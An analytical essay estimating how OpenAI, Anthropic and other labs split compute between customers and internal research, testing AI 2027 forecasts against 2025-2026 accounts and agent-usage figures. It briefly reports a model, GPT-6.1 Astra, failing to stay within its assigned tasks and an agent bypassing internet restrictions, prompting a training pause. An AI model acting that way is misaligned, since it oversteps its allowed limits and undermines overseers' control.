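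Renting out computing has since become SpaceX's main source of AI income, ahead of its own models, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). The rental division earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the company's revenue. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of all revenue that quarter, or about $5 billion.

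SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google allow either side to cancel with 90 days' notice, though in Anthropic's case only after an initial period that ends in early 2027. SpaceX could then use the chips to train Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that Meta, which has its own AI laboratory, was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for as much as $10 billion over two years.

The rentals are evidence against the idea that every laboratory would rather use its chips for its own research, but they are weaker evidence against Apollo's argument, which is about the leading company. SpaceX's Grok has trailed the models of OpenAI and Anthropic in both capabilities and revenue, so more research may not bring SpaceX any closer to the lead. The rentals could also increase the share of the world's chips that laboratories use internally, if Anthropic used the new capacity mainly for research.

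### Models that companies have held back

Companies have sometimes used a model for months before selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and said it spent that time on testing and safety work. Stix and colleagues also mention Voice Engine, a speech generator that OpenAI finished in late 2022, used for safety research, and made public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

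These cases show that a company can afford to wait half a year to release a model. They are weak evidence that companies wait in order to get ahead in research, because none of the models could do much research. Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is a superintelligent AI, has the clearest plan of that kind. Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep every earlier system to itself. It has no existing customers, so it would lose much less by doing this than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

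In 2026, companies mostly gave safety as their reason for holding models back. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in the spring, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its own safety rules. OpenAI still began releasing the model in early September, first to a limited group of organizations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

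OpenAI shelved the planned October release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A company's stated reason for holding back a model isn't conclusive, because safety sounds better than commercial advantage and a company can have both motives, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. How the company uses the model in the meantime is better evidence. A company that wants a research advantage would probably run the model internally as much as it can, while one that thinks the model is dangerous would probably restrict its own use as well.

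By that test, OpenAI's concern about safety in September looks genuine. Days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, the company stopped most training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use in which they could operate other software (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Such a pause delays the company's own research, because agents can't do much of it without writing and running code. A laboratory keeping a model for its research advantage would have little reason to accept that delay.

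The restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra are harder to interpret. A company that limits outsiders' use of a model may still give its own researchers the full version, and so gain a research advantage without intending to. Selling to a few selected organizations, as Dean foresaw for 2027, also brings in money while using few chips.

At the end of October 2026, Mowshowitz was still waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was still in an evaluation period. He thought Argon was almost certainly no match for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, because otherwise people would have heard about it "very loudly". He was assuming that a company with the best model wants everyone to know, while Apollo expects the opposite.

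Mowshowitz considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, and Anthropic had been selling it since September. Although it was short of chips, Anthropic had also cut the cost of a typical task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency, while keeping its profit margin. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had a better model that it was keeping for its own researchers.

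## What compute spending shows so far

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how it divides its chips between customers and research. But both companies rent nearly all of their chips, so their accounts show what they spend on compute and, separately, what it costs to serve customers. Those two figures are enough to roughly estimate the share of compute used for customers.

### Working out the share from revenue

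A company's gross margin is its gross profit as a fraction of its revenue. If *R* is revenue, *m* is the gross margin and *C* is all spending on compute, then

external share ≈ *R* × (1 − *m*) / *C*.

The numerator is the cost of serving customers. The formula is approximate because that cost can include things other than compute, and because a company may record the cost of serving free users elsewhere.

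Epoch AI collected Anthropic's 2025 figures from reports in The Information, which had seen the company's December projections of $4.5 billion in revenue, a 40% gross margin and $4.1 billion in training costs. At that margin, serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. According to Epoch AI's documentation, The Information put Anthropic's total spending on cloud compute at $6.8 billion, so about 40% of it went to serving customers.

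The costs of training and serving add up to exactly $6.8 billion, so the figures are consistent, but one outlet reported all of them, so this isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic's later stock-market filing gives slightly higher totals for the year, with $4.6 billion of revenue and the $7.3 billion of compute that Mowshowitz quotes. With the same margin, the external share would be 38%.

The margin is the weakest of the three inputs. An error of one percentage point in *m* moves the external share by *R*/*C* points, which is about two thirds of a point for Anthropic in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* describes other company projections, which put the 2025 margin at 50% on paying users, or 47% with free users included. Those margins would give external shares of 33% and 35% instead of 40%. The choice between the company's own projections can therefore move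 the result by seven points, more than twice the three-point fall in the external share between 2024 and 2025 in Dean's table for AI 2027.

An error in a company's margin changes its estimated external share more when the company earns more revenue per dollar of compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.8 times its compute bill, so each additional point of margin lowers the estimate by 1.8 points. Its margin of 85% gives an external share of 27%. A margin of 80% would give 36%, and 90% would give 18%.

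The formula also needs a margin calculated before reseller fees and marketing costs. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* explains that Anthropic pays fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude and records them under sales and marketing. Anthropic keeps 66% of its revenue after those fees and its marketing costs. Using 66% in the formula would give an external share of 62%, but this would wrongly count fees and advertising as compute spending.

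### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D in 2024, including training, and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024.

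Using the unrounded $1.8 billion gives an external share of 26%. Spreading the research cost over three years instead of two would imply $3 billion of research compute and an external share of 23%. If the $1 billion was the whole research bill, the external share was 31%. The documents included projections for the last quarter of the year.

Epoch AI has published less detail for 2025. In its introduction to the AI Chip Users explorer, it wrote that, according to reported figures, OpenAI split its compute "roughly evenly" between R&D and inference. Those figures would mean that the external share nearly doubled in a year.

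Audited OpenAI accounts leaked in June 2026 allow a check. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the main figures, which the Financial Times independently verified. The first three rows below come from that article, and the fourth is the cloud spending in Epoch AI's documentation.

| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
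| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.5 |
| R&D, including staff | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cloud compute | 6.8 | 16.3 |
| Cost of revenue as a share of cloud compute | 39% | 46% |

The 2025 result is close to an even split. The 2024 result is much higher than Epoch AI's, so the rise from 2024 to 2025 is seven points instead of more than 20.

The leaked accounts also give a reason to doubt the even split. In 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute, charged it $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, which puts the customers' share of the two charges at 36%. These charges cover only most of OpenAI's compute, because it also used other suppliers.

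Even 36% may be too high, because it may include the fifth of its revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft, about $2.6 billion in 2025. Zitron's figures don't show where OpenAI recorded that payment, but it is too large to be part of the $527 million that Microsoft received for sales and marketing or the $42 million for administration. OpenAI probably recorded it under cost of revenue, which would also explain why the Microsoft charges add up to $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute from all suppliers.

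Subtracting a fifth of revenue from the cost of revenue in each year leaves $1.9 billion for 2024 and $4.9 billion for 2025. The 2024 figure is close to the $1.8 billion in the investor documents. The external share would then rise only slightly, from 28% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

There is evidence against this lower estimate too. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference in the last four months of 2025, including inference for free users. The lower estimate would then leave less than $1 billion for the other eight months, unless OpenAI recorded much of its free users' inference outside the cost of revenue. The external share in 2025 was therefore between 30% and 50%. Every method that treats both years alike shows a rise from 2024, but the rise could have been as small as two percentage points.

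### Final training runs and two Chinese companies

Epoch AI also estimated how much of OpenAI's $5 billion went into the training runs that produced released models. The most expensive run was probably GPT-4.5's, at an estimated $130 million to $1.2 billion. That estimate combines ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run with a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted it to dollars. GPT-4o took between 10 and 50 trillion trillion operations. If the chips ran at 40% of an H100's theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic and cost $2 an hour, the larger number comes to about $70 million. Even if every model Epoch AI named had cost the most its ranges allow, with chips at $3 an hour, the final runs would have totaled roughly $2 billion. The other $3 billion went to experiments, data generation,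 unreleased models and other research.

This affects the date of claim (b), that internal work other than training runs exceeds the work of serving customers. If everything except final training runs counts as "other than training", OpenAI spent at least $3 billion on such work in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Claim (b) would then have been true two years earlier than in Dean's table. But the $3 billion includes any training runs for models that OpenAI never released, which should not count toward claim (b), and nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

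The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. At both companies, as at OpenAI, final training runs took a minority of R&D compute. Epoch AI used the accounts to test whether companies that are catching up spend a larger part of their R&D compute on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders and should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's accounts fit this idea but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

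Epoch AI's breakdown of spending puts both beside Anthropic. The last row follows from the two above it.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| External share | 40% | 21% | 5% |

Z.ai's external share in early 2025 was well below the 13% that Dean projects for the end of 2027, but Z.ai had not automated its research. It had few customers and was spending heavily to build better models, as young companies do. A low external share is therefore poor evidence of automated research unless the company also has many customers.

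### Anthropic's prospectus

The best breakdown for 2026 is in the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, so its leaked accounts are the closest equivalent.

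A fair comparison with Dean's external share has to include the cost of serving free users as well as paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $119 million in the first half of 2025 and $640 million in the first half of 2026.

| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 1.36 |
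| Free users, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.73 |
| All compute | 2.33 | 8.95 | 6.62 |
| External share, at most | 49% | 34% | |

Anthropic spent 71% of the increase on training, research and its own use of Claude, while it had more demand than it could serve. This is the published figure that most closely matches what the forecasts describe.

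The decline seems to have been gradual. Paying customers accounted for 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. If the 40% margin for the whole of 2025 is right, their share in the second half of that year was about 35%.

Anthropic could shift so much compute to research while its revenue grew 14-fold because the cost of serving customers fell relative to that revenue. In the first half of 2025, it spent 88 cents on serving customers for every dollar they paid. A year later it spent 15 cents. At the old rate, serving customers in 2026 would have cost $14.3 billion, well over the company's whole compute bill. The rate fell partly because of greater efficiency and partly because chips were scarce, since a company that can't serve everyone has little reason to lower its prices.

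Anthropic had also ordered its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so its compute bill for early 2026 reflects what the company expected in late 2024 and early 2025. The company could still decide how to use the chips once they arrived.

The third quarter may have reversed the trend. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, which reports on the amended prospectus of November 2. Subtracting the first half's costs leaves $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic spent about $5 billion of that on capacity it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts.

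Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter. If the gross margin was still 85%, paying customers accounted for 26% of compute spending, almost the same as before. But Anthropic buys short-term capacity when customer demand exceeds what it has. If it used all $5 billion of that capacity for paying customers and divided the rest as in the first half, paying customers accounted for 64% of compute spending and the gross margin fell to 63%. Since all its chips form one pool, you can't tell from the rental contracts which chips served whom.

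### Chips instead of dollars

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explorer (2026) estimates how many chips each of the five largest American developers uses. These are its estimates for the end of 2025, as published at launch.

| Developer | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
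| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The table gives only totals. There are no accounts from which to work out the external share for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), because each belongs to a larger company. The evidence on the split therefore covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, which have slightly less than half of the compute in the table.

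OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the power added each year into chips by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia chips as everyone else. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so it provides about 75% more computing for the same power. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's spending by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million it estimated from power.

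These numbers help test Dean's forecast, which he based on OpenAI. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate within each year, it averaged about 210,000 H100e in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. Dean's figures were 250,000 and 1 million, so his projection of the fleet's size in 2025 was nearly right. His figure of 300,000 for the chips serving customers that year may have been much further off. The number would be 450,000 if 50% of the fleet served customers, or 270,000 if 30% did.

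A share of spending equals a share of chips only if computing costs the same for research as for serving customers. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, yet OpenAI estimates that Anthropic had about three quarters as much power capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the difference, including growth late in the year and Anthropic's use of cheaper Amazon and Google chips. If Anthropic served customers on chips that cost 50% more per unit of computing than its research chips, its external share of 40% in dollars would be only 31% in H100e. No public figures show which chips it uses for which purpose.

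### What the accounts leave out

Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million pay. If OpenAI records some of the cost of serving free users outside its cost of revenue, the formula understates the external share. Some of that cost may be in sales and marketing, which rose from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion in 2025. But only $527 million of that spending went to Microsoft, and counting all of it as inference would raise the external share by about three percentage points.

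Anthropic's R&D costs cover both training runs and its staff's use of research agents. If it doubled the agents and shortened a training run to make room for them, those costs would stay the same. Claim (d), that research agents use more inference than customers, could therefore come true without any visible change in the accounts.

Anthropic's figures include the chips that its cloud partners use to serve Claude, but OpenAI's leave out those that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded its 20% share of the revenue from those chips. Since April 2026 it has received none of that revenue, so its accounts no longer reflect this use.

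Epoch AI estimates how counting cloud companies' chips changes each lab's external share. The cloud companies' share of revenue from reselling Claude was $360 million in 2025, which implies that total sales through them were roughly $1 billion and used about 10% of Anthropic's compute. Leaving out the chips used for those sales, as OpenAI does in its own accounting, would lower Anthropic's external share in 2025 from 40% to 33%. Microsoft's chips could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's own fleet. Including them would raise OpenAI's external share from 26% to as much as 41% in 2024, and from 50% to as much as 60% in 2025.

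An estimate of how much AI the public uses should include a cloud partner's chips. Those chips are less relevant to a forecast of a laboratory's choices, because the laboratory may not be able to move them to research.

### AI 2027's figures for 2024 and 2025

Dean published his table in April 2025, so his 2024 numbers were estimates for a year that had ended, and his 2025 numbers were mostly a forecast. The table below compares his external shares with the estimates from the accounts. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

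| External share | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 33% | 30% | 28% (whole year) |
| OpenAI, from Epoch AI's estimates | 26% | about 50% | – |
| OpenAI, cost of revenue | 39% | 46% | – |
| OpenAI, cost of revenue less Microsoft's fifth | 28% | 30% | – |
| Anthropic, paying customers | – | 38–40% | at most 27% |
| Anthropic, with free users | – | – | at most 34% |

Dean's 33% for 2024 is in the middle of the three estimates for OpenAI, the company he used as his model. His 30% for 2025 matches only the lowest estimate, and none of the three shows the share falling, so he was probably wrong about the direction. Anthropic's share did fall between early 2025 and early 2026, by considerably more than he expected for any company before 2027.

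OpenAI's rise is weak evidence against the forecast as a whole. Dean expected a large drop only once coding is automated in 2027, and none of the methods above can measure the drop of two or three points a year he expected before then. OpenAI also had a simpler reason to give its customers more compute in 2025, since its revenue grew 3.5-fold that year.

OpenAI could also reach the customer share at the end of Dean's table from a higher starting share. Suppose half of its 1.74 million H100e served customers at the end of 2025, and 13% of the 15 million he projects did so in the last quarter of 2027. The compute serving customers would grow from 870,000 H100e to almost 2 million, so OpenAI could make the whole shift without reducing it.

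OpenAI could also spend more on compute for customers in 2026 while giving them a smaller share of the total. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the external share fell from 50% to Dean's 28% within the year, spending on customers would still rise from about $8 billion to $14 billion.

The accounts weaken one reason for expecting the shift. In Dean's table, the external share declines slowly from 2024, which makes the later drop look like an existing trend accelerating. OpenAI's accounts don't show that trend, so a forecaster who expects its external share to fall sharply in 2027 has to rely almost entirely on the argument that automation will make research more valuable than sales. Anthropic's figures offer some support, but they can't show whether the extra research compute went to agents or to larger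 training runs.

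## How much AI work laboratories direct at their own research

Testing claim (d), that research agents use more inference than customers, requires data on the agents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such data since September 2026. OpenAI reports how much its researchers use agents, in dollars and hours, while Anthropic mostly reports how much of its research Claude does. Neither measure counts chips, but OpenAI's dollar figures can be roughly compared with its sales.

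### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) ranks members of the company's research organization by how much they use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000.

OpenAI also compared how long agents and people worked. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays, or about 25 hours, for every eight-hour workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time had been shorter than the time people worked. The investor Tunguz suggested that the ratio might only reflect an AI working 24 hours a day while a person works eight. Running time is also a poor measure of how much agents get done, since a stuck agent can run as long as one making progress.

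OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The figures cover most of these researchers' agent use. They measure inference, so they exclude the training jobs and other experiments that agents start. This exclusion makes the figures close to Dean's category of research automation in AI 2027.

In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, especially answering technical questions and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal.

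Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and to estimate task lengths.

### The November update

A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the median researcher's daily use at $2,400 in October and the 90th percentile at $23,000. The September figures were $1,500 and $11,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

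Agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The August figure of 3.1 was per workday of human labor, so the two may not be directly comparable. If people work five days out of seven, the August figure is equivalent to 2.2 per calendar day, and running time grew about 2.6-fold in two months instead of 1.8-fold.

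OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers giving agents different tasks. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models.

Most of the main ideas still came from people. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. Some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

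OpenAI also asked 101 research employees how much of their team's compute, and separately how much of its staff, they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of staff, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

These answers imply a rough upper limit on how much the agents raise research output. If output falls no faster than compute, losing 30% of compute reduces output by at most 30%. A researcher who finds that loss just acceptable therefore believes that agents raise output by at most 43%, since 1/0.7 is 1.43. The same calculation with staff gives at most 67%. Both limits are far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in March. However, the question was hypothetical, and respondents may have assumed that they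 would still have older agents. If so, their answers measure only the advantage of the newest ones.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, proposed an R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

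Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured, which would require it to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human help.

Anthropic built the index from a sample of about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how Anthropic carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of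 having AI evaluate its own work and that there is no standard method.

The index has risen sharply since February partly because it uses a threshold. By August, Claude was collaborating on roughly another 64% of the work without leading it. A slightly better model could move many of those tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once, and the index would jump even if the agents used no more compute.

The index does not measure compute, but Anthropic published two other percentages that limit how much the agents could have used. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven AI R&D. If the AI-driven work is part of the total, it used at most about half of the compute for AI R&D, because 12% of any larger share would exceed 6% of the total. This limit is too loose to test claim (d), because Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute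 for research and its own staff in the first half of 2026, and half of that is 33%, about the same as its customers' share.

### Research agents compared with sales

OpenAI published the median and the 90th percentile, but estimating the total requires the mean. One way to get it is to assume that use follows a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of each person's use follows a bell curve. Such curves often fit quantities that vary enormously from person to person. If *m* is the median and *p* the 90th percentile, then

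*s* = ln(*p*/*m*) / 1.28 and mean = *m* × e^(*s*²/2).

For August, *s* is 1.92 and the mean is about $3,800 per researcher per day, more than six times the median. If OpenAI has 2,000 researchers who each work 250 days a year, their agents use about $1.9 billion of inference a year at API prices. That would be about 5% of revenue if OpenAI was earning $40 billion a year.

The assumed revenue is about three times what OpenAI earned in 2025, and the headcount is a guess at the size of the whole research organization.

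The curve is also an assumption, and it matters most for the heaviest users. It gives the top tenth of researchers about three quarters of all use and the top hundredth about a third. With 2,000 researchers, the top hundredth is 20 people, who would each use an average of almost $130,000 a day. If nobody used more than the curve's 99th percentile of $52,000 a day, the mean across all researchers would fall to about $3,000.

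Vaughan (2026), writing about OpenAI's Codex data, provides a rough check on the heaviest users. In early June, OpenAI workers at the 99th percentile ran agents for a combined 71 hours a day. That was roughly nine times the average for researchers, whose agents ran for around eight hours a day at about that time. In the lognormal curve, the 99th percentile is 14 times the mean. These ratios are close enough to make the curve plausible, although Vaughan's figure includes employees outside research and measures hours instead of dollars.

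The mean has a minimum that holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The 40% of researchers between the median and the 90th percentile each use at least $600 a day, and the top 10% each use at least $7,000. Even if everyone else used nothing, the mean would be at least 0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000, or $940 a day. The two percentiles set no upper limit on the mean.

The next table repeats the calculation for later months, still assuming 2,000 researchers and 250 days.

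| Use at API prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median per day | $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile per day | $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| Lowest possible mean | $940 | $1,700 | $3,260 |
| Mean from the lognormal curve | $3,800 | $5,000 | $11,400 |
| Yearly total from the curve | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.7 billion |

Each row below changes one input to the August estimate and leaves the others at their central values. The high value for daily use assumes that "more than $7,000" meant $8,000. The high value for days assumes that OpenAI included weekends in its average.

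| Input | Central value | Value giving a lower share | Value giving a higher share | Agent use as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean use per researcher per day | $3,800 | $940 | $4,600 | 1.2% to 5.8% |
| Researchers | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.4% to 9.4% |
| Days per year | 250 | 220 | 365 | 4.1% to 6.9% |
| Revenue per year | $40 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | 2.7% to 6.3% |

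If all four inputs are wrong in the same direction, the share could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 22%. Even at 22%, research agents would use far less than customers.

AI 2027 forecasts that research agents will use 4% of compute in 2026 and customers 28%, so agents would use 14% as much as customers. OpenAI's ratio was probably well below that in August. The October total of $5.7 billion would be 14% of revenue if revenue were $40 billion, or 8% if it had grown to $70 billion. But the forecast is an average for the whole year, and OpenAI's agents did very little in the first few months, so its ratio for 2026 will almost certainly be lower than forecast, even if it reaches 14% by December.

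### From API prices to chips

The median researcher's $600 a day is calculated at API prices, and OpenAI's own cost is likely to be much lower. Some press reports treat these figures as spending, including Fortune (2026), which described the $600 as "computing costs".

According to the two companies' accounts, OpenAI spent about 67 cents on inference per dollar of revenue in late 2025, including inference for free users, and Anthropic spent about 15 cents in early 2026, excluding free users. At these rates, the August usage by OpenAI's agents, worth $1.9 billion at API prices, would cost between $0.3 billion and $1.3 billion in compute, or roughly 0.6% to 2.5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute this year. For October's $5.7 billion, the share would be 1.7% to 7.6%. Dean's 4% for 2026 lies within the October range and above the August one.

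The comparison with revenue also leaves out OpenAI's free users. If they still use 40% to 50% of inference compute, as they did in 2025, including them would cut the ratio of agents to customers by about the same percentage. The ratio would be lower still if subscribers get more inference per dollar than API customers do.

Prices and costs can also change independently. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI set the API prices of GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. Measured at list prices, a researcher who switched to the new model and used the same number of tokens would appear to use 20% less. According to ANI, OpenAI has said that one of its models helped reduce the cost of serving by 20%. Such an improvement frees chips without changing the value of use at list prices.

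List prices are a rough measure of the revenue a company gives up by using its own models when it is short of chips. If the average OpenAI researcher used $11,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, the company either had spare capacity or expected the agents' work to be worth about that much to its research.

### A rougher estimate for Anthropic

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That many agents running continuously for a year would accumulate about 263 million hours.

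Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which Claude agents tried to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers recovered about 23%. The agents ran for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in compute, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents running continuously would cost $5.9 billion a year, about 9% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter.

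OpenAI's figures give a much higher price of about $150 an hour (a mean of $3,800 a day divided by 25 hours of running time). At that price, Anthropic's agents would be worth almost 60% of its revenue. Even the lowest possible mean gives about $38 an hour, or 15% of revenue. Research agents could therefore be a much larger part of Anthropic's business than of OpenAI's, or the two companies could be counting differently.

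Some evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic count agent activity differently. If OpenAI has 2,000 researchers, its running time in August would amount to only about 2,000 agents running at once, a fifteenth of Anthropic's number. Anthropic also analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those came from the same 30,000 agents, each made about one decision every 80 seconds, which suggests that many were waiting for jobs to finish. Waiting agents use hardly any inference, so the lower price is probably the better guide.

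### Why the median is a poor guide to growth

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published in October 2026, Edelman and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that researchers' use of agents had recently been doubling about once a month. At October's estimates and a revenue of $70 billion, OpenAI's agents would have to use 12 times as much inference to match its sales, which is fewer than four doublings. If the trend continued and sales stayed flat, agents would start using more inference than customers in early 2027.

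Edelman and Emberson used breakpoint fits, which divide the data into periods and estimate a separate growth rate for each. Their estimate of monthly doubling applies only to the latest period. It fits the median's rise from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, but the median grew about 2.5-fold from mid-August to September and only 1.6-fold from September to October.

If the median researcher's AI use doubled every month for another year, it would reach almost $10 million a day in October 2027. For 2,000 researchers, that comes to about $5 trillion a year. This is close to the upper end of what Li and Bye calculated customers would pay, at current prices, for a fifth of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2027.

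Median AI use per researcher can rise much faster than total use when people in the middle of an organization start using something that others already use heavily. If 49 of 100 researchers each use $1,000 of AI a day and the other 51 each use $10, the median is $10 and the total is $49,510. If two of the lighter users then start using $1,000 a day, the median rises a hundredfold to $1,000, but the total rises by only 4%.

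OpenAI's median started from a similarly low level. Tunguz put it at $14 a day in late March, which makes the increase to $600 more than 40-fold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports a 124-fold increase since December for the typical research employee. Because use started so low, these multiples hardly indicate how far it can rise once everybody has adopted the tools.

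The increase was also not smooth. The software developer Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Research acceleration*, wrote that the median in OpenAI's chart stayed at around $150 to $165 a day into July, then jumped to about $600. He guessed that researchers had gained access to Astra. If he was right, one new model caused the jump, and fitting an exponential curve through it treats a single event as a continuing rate of growth.

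Running time is less affected by model prices, and it grew more slowly. Between May and October, it rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, doubling about every six weeks. But agents need chips that OpenAI also uses for experiments, training and customers, so their use can't keep growing faster than its total compute for long unless those other uses get a smaller share.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

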